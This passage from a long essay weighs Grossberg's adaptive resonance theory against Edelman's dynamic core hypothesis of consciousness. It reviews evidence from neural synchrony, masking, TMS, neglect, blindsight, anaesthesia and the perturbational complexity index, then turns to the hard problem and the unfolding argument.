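Joshua Berke and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of mice exploring a new place. Beta activity was low at first, rose as the mice explored and fell again as the place became familiar. ART can explain this. An unused category accepts almost any input, so mismatches become common only once the network has learned something to compare the input with, and they become rare again when learning is complete. In his 2025 review, Grossberg recalls telling Berke to expect this rise and fall before he knew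 it was the study's main finding. If he remembers correctly, this was a real prediction, although he made it in conversation and after the experiment. The result supports ART's account of learning but not its account of consciousness, because Grossberg holds that resonances in this part of the brain are never conscious.

Elizabeth Buffalo and colleagues published the third set in 2011. They found more gamma synchrony in the upper layers of the visual cortex and more of a slower rhythm in the deep layers, which broadly agrees with SMART. However, the slower rhythm was alpha rather than the faster beta rhythm that SMART predicts, and Grossberg summarises the result as "beta (or alpha)". The experiment compared layers but did not compare matches with mismatches, so it tested the model's claims about where the rhythms occur more than its claims about their function.

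A more direct test by André Bastos and colleagues in 2020 gave the opposite result. When they showed monkeys predictable and unpredictable pictures, the predictable ones went with more alpha and beta activity and the unpredictable ones with more gamma. Grossberg could reply that the brain soon matches an unpredicted picture to another category, and that this match produces the gamma. To test this, researchers would need to separate the mismatch from the recognition that can follow within a fraction of a second.

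In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) found that bursts of gamma synchrony accompanied perceptual switches during binocular rivalry and repeated at the slower theta rhythm. They interpreted each burst as the formation of a new assembly of neurons, an idea close to Edelman's dynamic core. In *Alpha oscillations mediate inhibitory control and perceptual transitions during binocular rivalry*, Mokri, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025) instead found a decrease in alpha activity, and proposed that alpha plays a role in the inhibition behind the alternation. Grossberg's and Edelman's theories both involve inhibition, but neither predicted this decrease in alpha.

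### Seeing without extra synchrony

If synchrony binds the parts of an object, neurons that respond to the same object should fire together more than neurons that respond to different ones. In 1998 Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse tested this in V1 of awake monkeys, using a textured figure on a textured background. Pairs in which one neuron responded to the figure and the other to the background fired in synchrony about as often as pairs in which both responded to the figure. Lamme had already found that V1 neurons fire faster when they respond to a figure, so the cells did distinguish it from the background, but by their firing rate rather than their synchrony.

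Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner found a similar problem in 2003. Two overlapping gratings that move in different directions can look like a single moving plaid or like two sheets sliding over each other. Thiele and Stoner recorded from neurons in MT, a motion area, that responded to one grating or the other. The neurons' firing was no more synchronised when the gratings looked like a plaid. These results are a bigger problem for Edelman's theory than for Grossberg's, because Edelman's relies on correlated timing to solve the binding problem. However, these experiments did not test synchrony between areas, and Edelman could still say that this is the important kind.

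Gamma activity also depends on the task people are doing. In a study published in 2014, Michael Pitts and colleagues gave people a task while showing them patterns of short lines, which sometimes formed shapes that were irrelevant to the task. Many people did not notice the shapes until the researchers asked about them. They then repeated the task, now seeing the shapes, and finally did a task about the shapes. The gamma response appeared only in the final task, although people had also seen the shapes when they repeated the first one.

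Scalp recordings of gamma also pick up activity at similar frequencies from muscles around the eyes, which produce it when the eyes make tiny involuntary movements. Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that these movements could explain a gamma response that researchers had often attributed to the brain. Such findings weaken much of the older evidence that gamma synchrony accompanies seeing, though they do not show that it never does.

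### What the Cogitate study implies

The most thorough test of sustained synchrony so far was designed to compare two rival theories of consciousness, neither of them Grossberg's or Edelman's. One was Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), and the other was global neuronal workspace theory, in which the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast information across the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, by the Cogitate consortium. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and researchers who favoured neither collected and analysed the data.

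The study included 256 people, who had brain scans, MEG or, for 34 patients, recordings from electrodes inside the skull. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and responded only to a few targets. Every picture was easy to see. For the main tests of synchrony, the researchers used pictures that were irrelevant to the current task, which reduced the influence of having to report what they saw.

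IIT's supporters predicted that areas that respond to faces or objects would stay in gamma synchrony with V1 and V2 for as long as the person saw the picture. But in the patients, synchrony ended within about 0.75 seconds and occurred only at 2 to 25 Hz. Most of it came from the initial response to the picture, which can make activity in two areas rise and fall together even if they do not exchange signals. A different measure, based on changes in the strength of activity, did show gamma connectivity between object areas and V1 and V2, but this was also brief.

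The study had only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. In the main analysis of the patients' data, the results were 1.15 to 4.9 times as likely without the predicted gamma synchrony as with it. The lower figure is almost no evidence either way. The MEG results favoured no synchrony by a factor of more than 3, but MEG measures timing from outside the head, where noise is a bigger problem.

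Ferrante and colleagues regard the prediction about connectivity as distinctive to IIT and note that synchrony theory, for example, does not make it. The dynamic core hypothesis does not clearly make it either. The core's states are brief, so short periods of synchrony fit Edelman's theory better than continuous synchrony would. But a person can look at a face for 1.5 seconds and see it continuously. If each state lasts only a few hundred milliseconds, Edelman's theory has to explain what keeps the experience steady from one state to the next.

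Grossberg's theory is more vulnerable to this result, because he defines resonance as a sustained exchange and expects a good match to produce gamma. But the study did not examine the surface–shroud resonance between V4 and the posterior parietal cortex, which he thinks supports seeing. It also looked for synchrony that was stronger for one kind of picture than for another. A surface–shroud resonance should form around any visible surface, so it might be equally strong for a face and a chair, in which case the comparison would miss it. A feature–category resonance should differ between them, but Grossberg places it between V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, so the lack of sustained synchrony with V1 and V2 does not rule it out.

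Another finding from the study may be harder for Grossberg to explain. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did. Most responded briefly when the face appeared. Information about which way the face was pointing faded from the posterior cortex after about half a second, although the patient could presumably still see which way it was pointing. If a resonance between features and categories sustains the perception of a face, more of the cells involved should remain active. Grossberg could attribute some of the decline to synapses that weaken with use, as he does in rivalry, or say that a few cells are enough to sustain a resonance, but his theory does not specify how many are needed.

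*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) treats this difficulty as part of a general one. It argues that such a study tests a class of predictions, which several theories may share, and that two theories can be told apart only where they make opposing predictions about the same measurement. ART and the theory of reentry have not been tested this way. Ferrante and colleagues also lacked recordings from single neurons, which experiments on animals could provide. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such experiments in monkeys and mice, but they would test the same two theories that Ferrante and colleagues tested.

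A similar experiment could test Grossberg's and Edelman's theories. Researchers could record from V4, the posterior parietal cortex and several more distant areas while a monkey experienced binocular rivalry, and use its eye movements to infer which image it saw. Grossberg's theory implies that V4 and the parietal cortex should resonate for as long as the monkey sees either image, while Edelman's implies that the neurons responding to that image should also interact with the more distant areas.

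## Evidence from masking, brain stimulation, brain damage and anaesthesia

Synchrony could accompany seeing without contributing to it, so a stronger test is to disrupt feedback and see whether awareness fails. Grossberg's and Edelman's theories both predict that it will, so such an experiment can easily support both without showing which is right. It can distinguish between them only where they disagree about what the feedback must do.

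### Masks that outlast the target

Most masks appear just after the target, so signals from the mask might catch up with signals from the target on their way up through the visual system. In *Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events*, Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000) used masks that appeared at the same time as the target. In one experiment, observers saw as many as 16 small rings, each with a gap on one side, for 10 milliseconds. Four dots surrounded one of the rings, and observers had to say where its gap was.

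When the dots vanished with the rings, the task was easy. But when there were many rings and the dots stayed on for another 160 or 320 milliseconds, observers often saw only an empty space between the dots. Moving the dots closer to the ring or further away made little difference, which counts against the idea that neighbouring contours suppress each other. In a later experiment with the same kind of mask, the dots had no effect when the target was alone on the screen.

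Di Lollo and colleagues proposed that the first sweep of signals produces a tentative interpretation, which returns to earlier areas to be checked against the current input. If the ring has disappeared by then, the interpretation does not match the input, and the observer sees only what is still on the screen. With more rings on the screen, attention takes longer to reach the right one, so that ring is more likely to have disappeared before the check.

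In their model, signals complete one cycle every 13 milliseconds. For practised observers, attention takes about 10 milliseconds per ring, so with 16 rings it arrives after 160 milliseconds, or about 12 cycles. The chance of identifying the target is then

(1/K) × T² / (T² + M² + N²)

T, M and N are the strengths of the target, the mask and background noise, and K is a constant of about 0.5. While the ring and dots are both on screen, T and M are 1 and N is 0.4, so the chance is about 93 per cent. Once the ring disappears, T decays but the dots keep M high. If T has halved by the time attention arrives, the chance is only about 35 per cent. The model accounted for between 78 and 98 per cent of the variance in each of five experiments.

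This explanation resembles ART, and Di Lollo and colleagues cite Grossberg for the idea that returning signals test hypotheses about the input. But their model has no vigilance level or reset, and the simplest ART algorithm would not reset here. Suppose the ring has the code 1100, the dots have the code 0011, and the category for the two together is 1111. When the ring vanishes, the input becomes 0011. The category includes every feature still in view, so the match is perfect. The ring's feature cells would become inactive, but the category would stay active, and the observer might still know where the gap had been.

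With complement coding, which also marks absent features, the match falls to 2/4, so a vigilance above 0.5 produces a reset. ART can explain this masking as a reset, but only if the circuit detects that a feature has disappeared. This is an inference from the algorithm, and a fuller model of surfaces might behave differently.

The results may not require reentry. Francis and Hermens (2002), in *Comment on "Competition for consciousness among visual events"*, reproduced some of them with three older models of masking by assuming that the mask has a stronger effect when attention is spread over more items. Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2002), in *Object Substitution Without Reentry?*, replied that attention is too coarse to strengthen the dots without also strengthening a ring only a sixth of a degree away. They also said that only one of the three models was strictly feedforward, and that it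 relied on a kind of inhibition that largely disappears when the eyes have adapted to the dark, yet their observers showed strong masking in the dark. These are good objections to that model, but another feedforward model might avoid them.

Later experiments also cast doubt on one of the main results. Di Lollo and colleagues had found that a longer mask impaired performance more when there were more rings, as expected if the mask interrupts repeated cycles. *Set-size and mask duration do not interact in object substitution masking* did not find this interaction, and argues that the earlier result could be a ceiling effect. When there are few rings, observers get nearly everything right, which can hide the mask's effect. Filmer, Mattingley and Dux (2014), in *Size (mostly) doesn't matter*, gave observers eight possible answers instead of four and found very little evidence of the interaction.

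Brain recordings provide better evidence that masks disrupt feedback. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2007), in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*, recorded from the scalp while people tried to detect a textured square. With a mask, their accuracy fell to chance. The masked square still activated visual areas beyond V1 early on, but the signals that researchers usually attribute to reentry were absent. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* describes similar findings in monkeys. A mask weakened the later V1 activity that distinguishes a figure from its background, but the neurons still responded selectively to orientation.

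Behavioural evidence gives some support too. In *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*, Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch (2014) reasoned that a mask that disrupts only feedback should not affect an eye movement triggered before feedback begins. Masks did not affect the fastest eye movements, although low contrast impaired them.

However, not every result fits the view that the early feedforward sweep survives masking while later feedback fails. In *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* (2025), the tasks that should have depended most on feedback suffered most from the earliest masks. The paper suggests that feedback may begin sooner in these tasks, or that masking may also disrupt early feedforward signals.

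On balance, masking favours theories in which seeing depends on returning signals, but it does not separate Grossberg's from Edelman's.

### Interrupting signals on their way back to V1

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to produce a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in the cortex beneath. In *Cerebral visual motion blindness* (1992), pulses over the motion area V5, also called MT, made people temporarily unable to see motion. Pulses can also make people see flashes of light called phosphenes, which often move if the coil is over V5.

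Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001), in *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*, used these phosphenes to study feedback. They gave one pulse to V5, strong enough to produce a moving phosphene, and another to V1, too weak to produce one. When the V1 pulse came about 5 to 45 milliseconds after the V5 pulse, people stopped seeing the motion, and sometimes saw no phosphene at all.

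The phosphene in this experiment did not come from the eyes, so the second pulse could not have interrupted a visual signal on its way up through V1. It probably disrupted a signal coming back from V5. Juha Silvanto and colleagues supported this explanation in 2005 by reversing the strengths of the pulses. A weak pulse to V5 shortly before a strong one to V1 gave the V1 phosphene some of the motion that people normally see when V5 is stimulated. Activity in V5 therefore seems to influence what people see by acting through V1.

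V5 can still help people judge motion without awareness. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2018) tested patterns moving at 4.4 or 23 degrees of visual angle per second. Pulses to V5 about 53 milliseconds after the pattern appeared reduced accuracy for fast motion, but this early processing was decoupled from awareness of the motion. The proposed explanation is that some signals reach V5 directly from structures below the cortex, before others arrive through V1.

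The phosphene experiments fit Edelman's theory slightly better than Grossberg's, because Edelman's does not require the returning signal to match anything. Under ART's matching rule, an expectation should not fire feature cells without matching input from below. People saw these phosphenes without any such input, and the feedback to V1 still mattered. Grossberg could reply that an artificial pulse is not a learned expectation, so it may not trigger the usual inhibition.

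### Where feedback meets input inside a neuron

Many of the large neurons in layer 5 of the cortex have a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches up to the surface. Much of the feedback from other areas arrives at the top of this dendrite, while signals from the senses mostly arrive nearer the cell body. Matthew Larkum and colleagues found in slices of rat brain that a modest input to the top of the dendrite has little effect alone, but if it coincides with firing at the cell body, calcium rushes into the dendrite and the neuron fires a burst.

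In 2016 Naoya Takahashi, Larkum and colleagues tested whether this affects perception. They trained mice to lick when a whisker moved, and measured calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the touch area of the cortex. Activity in some dendrites was related to whether the mice detected weak movements. When the researchers suppressed the dendrites, the mice needed a stronger movement to respond. When they activated the dendrites, the mice responded to weaker movements, and also licked more often when the whisker had not moved.

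This is causal evidence, but a lick is not necessarily a sign of experience. In 2020 the same group found that the effect came from layer 5 neurons that send their output below the cortex, not those that project only to other parts of the cortex and nearby forebrain structures. The dendrites might therefore affect the decision to lick more than the sensation. Or the output might reach the thalamus and return to the cortex, and so could be part of the exchange Edelman proposed.

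More recent experiments have activated selected neurons one by one. In 2025 Hyeyoung Shin, Hillel Adesnik and colleagues found neurons in mouse V1 that responded to an illusory edge, one that the surrounding shapes imply but is not in the picture. When the researchers activated these neurons with light while showing no picture, V1 produced a pattern of activity like the one for the illusory edge. They propose that these neurons receive feedback from later areas and spread it locally. Grossberg's model also completes missing edges, but uses bipole cells in V2. The experiment showed how feedback could shape activity in V1 but did not test whether the mice saw an edge.

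The findings on dendrites favour ART a little, because ART, unlike Edelman's theory, specifies that feedback should amplify input it matches and have much less effect alone. The extra licks don't necessarily contradict ART, because the researchers activated the dendrites without the inhibition that, in ART, accompanies an expectation. The findings also support any other theory of attention that uses the same kind of amplification. None of these experiments tested for a reset.

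### Spatial neglect

After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people develop spatial neglect and stop noticing things on their left. *The Neural Correlates of Access Consciousness and Phenomenal Consciousness Seem to Coincide* describes patients who shave only the right side of their face and eat only the food on the right side of the plate. Damage to the eyes or to V1 does not explain the condition.

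Grossberg explains visual neglect as a failure of the surface–shroud resonance between V4 and the parietal cortex. If the parietal cortex in one hemisphere cannot form a shroud, the patient should not consciously see surfaces on the opposite side. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* adds that parietal damage impairs sustained attention and reaching, as we would expect from his theory.

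The theory can also explain a common symptom called extinction. Many patients can see a single object on their left but stop seeing it when another appears on their right. If shrouds compete, a weak one on the left could survive alone but lose to a stronger one on the right.

Some other facts are harder to explain:

- Severe neglect usually follows damage to the right hemisphere. A common explanation is that the right hemisphere deals with both sides of space and the left hemisphere only with the right side. Grossberg could adopt this, but it does not follow from the idea of resonance.
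- Researchers disagree about which damage is responsible. *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control* lists the lower parietal lobe, a groove in the temporal lobe, the size of the damaged area and disruption of a wider network.
- Some patients also neglect the left side of scenes they imagine, when there is no surface in front of them for a shroud to fit.

Damage to both parietal lobes is a more serious problem for Grossberg's theory. Jaswal (2012), in *The Importance of Being Relevant*, describes a patient with this damage, GK, who could join parts into shapes but could not combine shapes with their colours. If seeing requires a parietal shroud, GK should have seen very little, yet he evidently saw enough to put shapes together. Grossberg could reply that some of the parietal cortex survived. But Jaswal also reports that a TMS pulse over the parietal cortex, 150 to 200 milliseconds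 after the display, made healthy people combine features wrongly. This suggests that parietal feedback helps bind features, not that it makes them visible.

Neglect is also not specific evidence for a surface–shroud resonance. Lanyon and Denham (2010), in *Modelling Visual Neglect*, damaged the parietal area on one side of an existing model of attention and visual search. The model's simulated eye movements then showed neglect, and an area in its "what" stream responded less to objects on the neglected side. A loss of attention was enough to produce both results.

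Edelman's theory can explain neglect if activity related to the left side no longer joins the dynamic core. This explanation is less specific than Grossberg's, since it doesn't say why parietal damage should matter so much. But it also makes the theory easier to reconcile with GK, because the core could continue without its parietal neurons. If a patient had clearly lost the whole posterior parietal cortex on both sides but still saw colours and surfaces, that would be evidence against Grossberg's account of seeing, but not against Edelman's.

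### Blindsight

People with damage to V1 are usually blind in the corresponding part of their visual field. Some can guess better than chance where an object is or which way it is moving, while denying that they see it. This ability, called blindsight, shows that visual signals can guide behaviour without reported awareness.

The patient GY had lost nearly all of his left V1 and was blind on his right side, apart from a small area near the centre. Cowey and Walsh applied TMS to his visual areas in 2000, as described in *Awareness in primary visual cortex*. He saw phosphenes when they stimulated the intact hemisphere but not when they stimulated the surviving visual areas on the damaged side. This fits the idea that V5 needs to send signals back to V1.

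In 2007, however, Silvanto and colleagues stimulated V5 in both of GY's hemispheres at the same time, and he saw a moving phosphene that extended into his blind side. V1 in the damaged hemisphere is therefore not necessary for visual experience on the blind side, although V1 in the other hemisphere may have contributed.

Blindsight is also a poor test of feedback, because a patient without V1 has lost both the main source of input to later visual areas and a destination for feedback from those areas. Azzopardi and Cowey (2001), in *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients*, found that motion processing in the blind area was severely impaired. Perhaps these patients fail to see because the signals are too poor, not because the feedback is missing. Azzopardi and Cowey also argued against a direct route to V5 specialised for fast motion, the kind of route proposed in the more recent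 TMS study.

In Grossberg's theory, the damaged visual system cannot complete the boundaries and surfaces that a shroud needs, and the guesses presumably rely on circuits that do not support conscious seeing. In Edelman's theory, the surviving activity influences behaviour without joining the core. Neither explanation is precise enough to be tested by blindsight alone. Both theories would have to explain why the surviving visual areas, which still have two-way connections with much of the cortex, usually fail to produce a normal experience.

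### Anaesthesia, sleep and seizures

The dynamic core hypothesis explains why the widespread synchrony that Edelman and Gally describe under propofol should end consciousness. Ten neuronal groups that can each be active or silent have 1,024 possible combinations if they vary independently, but only two if they all switch on and off together. The synchronised groups would still be integrated, but each state would rule out only one alternative, as in the photodiode.

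Seizures provide some support. Boly and colleagues report that synchrony increases across much of the brain when people lose consciousness during temporal or parietal lobe seizures. The overall level of brain activity is a less reliable sign of lost consciousness. Frontal and parietal activity falls in absence seizures, which cause brief lapses of consciousness, but metabolism in these areas rises during the stiff phase of a convulsive seizure.

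Non-rapid-eye-movement (non-REM) sleep seems to involve the opposite problem, since most of the correlated activity occurs within isolated parts of the brain. The dynamic core hypothesis can explain this as a loss of integration. But a hypothesis that attributes unconsciousness to either too much or too little coordination could fit almost any result, unless researchers measure integration and differentiation independently.

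Other researchers have looked for a loss of feedback. In 2011 Mélanie Boly and colleagues compared 22 healthy people with 8 patients in a vegetative state and 13 in a minimally conscious state, who show limited but definite signs of awareness. They played sequences of tones with occasional changes, then fitted models of how brain areas influenced each other. The vegetative patients had weaker feedback from the frontal to the temporal cortex than the healthy group, but their feedforward signals seemed intact. Boly and colleagues later found a similar loss of feedback under the anaesthetic propofol.

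In 2013 UnCheol Lee and colleagues extended this to three anaesthetics, using scalp recordings from surgical patients given ketamine (30 patients), propofol (9) or sevoflurane (9). With each drug, signalling from frontal to parietal areas fell when patients stopped responding, while signalling in the other direction changed less. These measures of signalling are statistical estimates of whether one signal helps predict another, so they do not prove that particular fibres stopped carrying feedback.

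Ketamine complicates the conclusion, because people often report vivid dreams after being unresponsive under it. If they had these dreams while frontal feedback was weak, such feedback may be needed more for responding to the world than for consciousness. Grossberg and Edelman could both accept this, since feedback within the back of the brain might have continued.

Experiments on mice suggest how anaesthetics could block the effect of feedback. In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Larkum used light to activate the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons. In awake mice this strongly affected activity near the cell bodies, but under three kinds of anaesthesia the effect almost disappeared. An anaesthetic might therefore let signals reach the top of a neuron but prevent them from influencing its output. That would interfere with both resonance and reentry.

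Grossberg has not made as direct a prediction about anaesthesia as Edelman and Gally have. The natural prediction from his theory, ART, is that people lose consciousness when a drug prevents resonances that include sensory or emotional feature cells. Weak feedback would prevent these resonances, and widespread synchrony might too if it broke up the patterns of features. But synchrony alone should not prevent resonance, since ART associates the two.

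Grossberg models slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, in which cortical neurons alternate between active "up" states and silent "down" states. He explains this alternation with the same circuits that support attention and reset in waking life, but with less acetylcholine. In ART, low acetylcholine means low vigilance and so fewer resets. Low vigilance should make a resonance easier to achieve, so it doesn't explain why the sleeper is unconscious. A better explanation within ART would be that the silent periods end each resonance too soon, though this is an inference from the model.

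Boly and colleagues also mention studies in which anaesthesia increased synchrony at beta and gamma frequencies between areas near the midline of the frontal and parietal lobes. This is a problem for the view that fast synchrony is a sign of consciousness. Grossberg could reply that these areas lack the right feature cells, and Edelman could reply that the synchrony was too uniform. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the activity still carried detailed information about colours, shapes or sounds. If it did, but the brain as a whole had very few available states, ART would give more reason to expect an experience than the dynamic core hypothesis would.

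### The perturbational complexity index

In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced a way to measure integration and differentiation together. They gave the cortex a TMS pulse, recorded the response from the scalp and estimated which parts of the cortex responded at each moment. They wrote the result as a grid of ones and zeros and measured how far a computer could compress it. For example, 0101010101 compresses to "01 five times", but 0110100010 has no obvious pattern to shorten.

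The perturbational complexity index is the length of the compressed pattern, adjusted for the amount of activity. It is low if the response stays in one place, because most of the grid is zeros, or if the response spreads everywhere in the same form, because the grid repeats itself. It is high only if the response spreads and differs from place to place.

| State | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
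| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| All unconscious conditions in healthy people, including three anaesthetics | 0.12–0.31 |

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.31 using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, and it classified all of them correctly. When they then applied it to patients with brain injuries, 36 of 38 in a minimally conscious state scored above it, as did 9 of 43 in a vegetative state. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it.

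In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave three groups of six people propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. Scores on the index were low with propofol and xenon, and those people reported no experiences on waking. With ketamine, scores stayed near waking levels, and people reported vivid dreams. The index therefore matched later reports of experience better than it matched responsiveness.

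This is the best evidence so far for the dynamic core hypothesis as an account of the level of consciousness. The experimenters triggered the activity, so its spread reflects causal influence, which passively recorded correlations may not. The hypothesis also specified in advance that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation, and a high score is hard to get without some of each.

The index is still only an indirect test of Edelman's theory. It measures how varied the response to a pulse is, not how many states the brain could enter. It also does not show that signals returned to where they started, so a long one-way chain of different responses could score highly without any reentry. Massimini had worked with Tononi, and the index draws on both integrated information theory and the older hypothesis. Its success therefore does not favour Edelman's version over Tononi's.

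It is even weaker evidence for or against ART, which sets no minimum level of complexity for the brain as a whole. A person looking at a blank wall and a person watching a film could have similar scores, because the index measures how the brain responds to a pulse, not what the person sees. But a low score could in principle help distinguish the theories. Suppose people repeatedly described a clear, simple experience, such as a plain red field, from periods when their score was as low as in dreamless sleep. This would seriously challenge the dynamic core hypothesis, but it would not challenge ART as long as the cells for red had been resonating.

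## Whether a feedback circuit can explain experience

A doctor could use the perturbational complexity index to find conscious patients without knowing why a complex brain response should come with any experience. It helps to separate three claims about feedback:

1. It accompanies consciousness.
2. It is necessary for consciousness.
3. It explains why there is any experience at all.

Many neuroscientists accept that feedback accompanies consciousness and that it is necessary for consciousness. Recordings of synchrony bear on the first claim, and experiments with masks, magnetic pulses and anaesthetics bear on the second. According to *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States*, most theories of the brain mechanisms of consciousness give feedback a key role and treat feedforward processing alone as unconscious.

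The philosopher David Chalmers called the question of why there is any experience the hard problem. Someone could apparently know everything about how a brain responds to a red cup and still wonder why seeing the cup feels like anything. Crick and Koch (2003) wrote that nobody had a plausible explanation, so they looked for the neural events that go with particular experiences and hoped this would make the problem clearer.

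Grossberg makes all three claims, and so did Edelman. Seth recalls that Edelman wanted to map the properties of experience onto brain mechanisms, not just list the brain activity that accompanies it. But Edelman also thought that people expect too much of such an explanation.

### A model that mirrors the experience

Philosophers call the apparent gulf between brain processes and experience the explanatory gap. Grossberg wrote in 2020 that this gap "actually started to be closed 40 years ago", with his 1980 paper. His reason is that interactions between the cells in his models "mimic detailed properties of conscious psychological experiences".

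Grossberg's models match the shape, extent, brightness and timing of what people perceive. In the illusion of the pale blue square, for example, the blue in his model of vision stops at the same edge as the tint the viewer sees. His model of hearing reproduces the timing in Repp's experiments with "ib" and "ba".

A match between a circuit's activity and an experience covers the experience's structure but not its quality. Suppose one person sees red the way another sees green, and vice versa, with every relation between colours left intact. An equation that gives the cells for red an activity of 0.44 would describe both people equally well. Human colour vision may not be symmetrical enough for a perfect swap, but the difficulty doesn't depend on one, because the equation would also give 0.44 if the activity came with no experience at all.

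Grossberg could reply that mysteries are usually solved by explaining one property at a time. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, point out that biologists understand life without a "theory of life", because they can explain reproduction, self-regulation and the other processes that distinguish living things. Perhaps models can likewise explain experience completely by reproducing its properties one by one.

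The comparison with life helps Grossberg only if experience is also a collection of things that brains do. Reproduction is something organisms do, so an account of how they do it leaves nothing more to explain. People disagree about whether the same is true of seeing red. Grossberg's models explain much of why a blue tint has the shape it has, given that the viewer experiences something, but much less of why the viewer experiences anything.

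An evolutionary explanation has the same limit. Grinde argues in *Describing and explaining consciousness* (2023) that explaining a biological feature requires saying what it was for and how it evolved. He proposes that feelings gave animals a common scale for comparing their options. Like Grossberg's "seeing is for reaching", this proposal may show what a brain signal is for, but not why it should feel like anything.

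### Core activity that entails experience

Edelman's answer was that the activity of the dynamic core entails experience. He compared this to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, whose structure determines which wavelengths of light it absorbs. A molecule with that structure could not have absorbed different wavelengths, and no further process is needed to get from the structure to the absorption. Edelman thought it was likewise a mistake to look for an extra step that converts the core's activity into experience.

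The analogy also shows a gap in the theory, because nobody can work out from a pattern of core activity that it must be an experience of red, whereas a chemist can work out from haemoglobin's structure roughly which wavelengths it absorbs and why blood becomes brighter when it picks up oxygen. A reader commenting on *a unified theory of consciousness* (2011), the blog Conscious Entities' review of a paper by Edelman, Gally and Baars, objected that the paper describes correlations but never specifies the entailment. The paper itself describes explaining how the brain "functions to actually entail consciousness" as the "truly hard problem".

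Edelman's answer to this demand was that qualia are discriminations. On this view, seeing red consists in the core being in one state rather than any of an enormous number of others. If that is all there is to seeing red, nothing remains to be explained. But brains also make discriminations that people do not experience, such as GY's correct guesses about motion in his blind area. Edelman could answer that only discriminations by the core count. That would identify where to look for experience, but would not explain why a discrimination should feel like something when the core makes it but not when another circuit does.

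Edelman also argued that critics ask for something no theory could give. In a 2003 paper excerpted in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009), he wrote that "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane". A description of tasting wine cannot give the reader the taste, because only the animal itself can have its experiences. This is right, but it doesn't resolve the hard problem. A theory of hurricanes explains why warm water and rotating air must produce strong winds, and resolving the hard problem requires an equally good account of why core activity must produce experience.

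### Whether an entailed experience does anything

In the 2003 paper, Edelman used C′ for the activity of the core and C for the experience it entails. He wrote that C′ causes people's actions and further core activity, whereas C states are "informational even if not causal". This looks like epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product with no effects, which would mean that the pain of a burn never makes anyone pull their hand away.

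It's hard to see how something without effects could inform anyone. On this view, when a person says "I see red", C′ moves their lips and their experience contributes nothing to the sentence describing it. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* assumes instead that people can remember and report an experience only because neurons process it.

Edelman's best reply is that core activity (C′) entails experience (C), so C′ cannot occur without C, and a person who says "I see red" because of C′ is always right. Similarly, a barometer reading is a good guide to storms because low pressure causes both, even though neither causes the other. However, people trust barometers because they have compared the readings with storms. If C has no effects, nobody can compare C′ with C from outside, so we have to take the entailment on trust.

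A better option is to treat C and C′ as one event under two descriptions. Conscious Entities compares consciousness, on one reading of Edelman, to the waves on the surface of the sea. Understanding waves requires studying how water moves, but waves can still sink ships. On this view, the experience would cause whatever the core activity causes. The haemoglobin analogy fits too, since the way blood absorbs light has effects. However, Edelman and his colleagues wrote in 2011 that "consciousness itself is not causal", which is difficult to reconcile with this reading.

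Grossberg avoids this difficulty by proposing that conscious seeing helps guide action, but his proposal works only if the experience and the resonance are the same event.

### The unfolding argument

A separate objection is that experiments could never show that feedback matters for consciousness in the first place. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, direct it at theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of connections, chiefly Tononi's integrated information theory and Lamme's recurrent processing theory. The argument has four premises:

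1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. If two systems always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some type of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

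Doerig and colleagues argue that any theory on which only recurrent systems are conscious is either false or unscientific. Their argument concerns a feedforward copy of a conscious brain that reports exactly the same experiences as the original. If the theory's supporters accept that the copy could also be conscious, the theory is false. If they insist that the copy is unconscious, no experiment can support them.

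A two-cell circuit shows how the copying works. Cell F fires if a light flashes or if cell C was active one step earlier, unless a reset signal arrives. C fires whenever F does. After one flash, F and C therefore keep each other active until a reset. The circuit's output is "yes" while F is firing.

To unfold this circuit over four steps, an engineer builds four copies of each cell, F1 to F4 and C1 to C4. C1 sends its signal to F2, C2 to F3 and C3 to F4, and no signal returns to a cell that has already acted.

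| Step | Flash | Reset | Two-cell loop | Eight-cell copy | Answer of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | F and C fire | F1 and C1 fire | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | F and C fire | F2 and C2 fire | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Silent | F3 and C3 stay silent | No |
| 4 | No | No | Silent | F4 and C4 stay silent | No |

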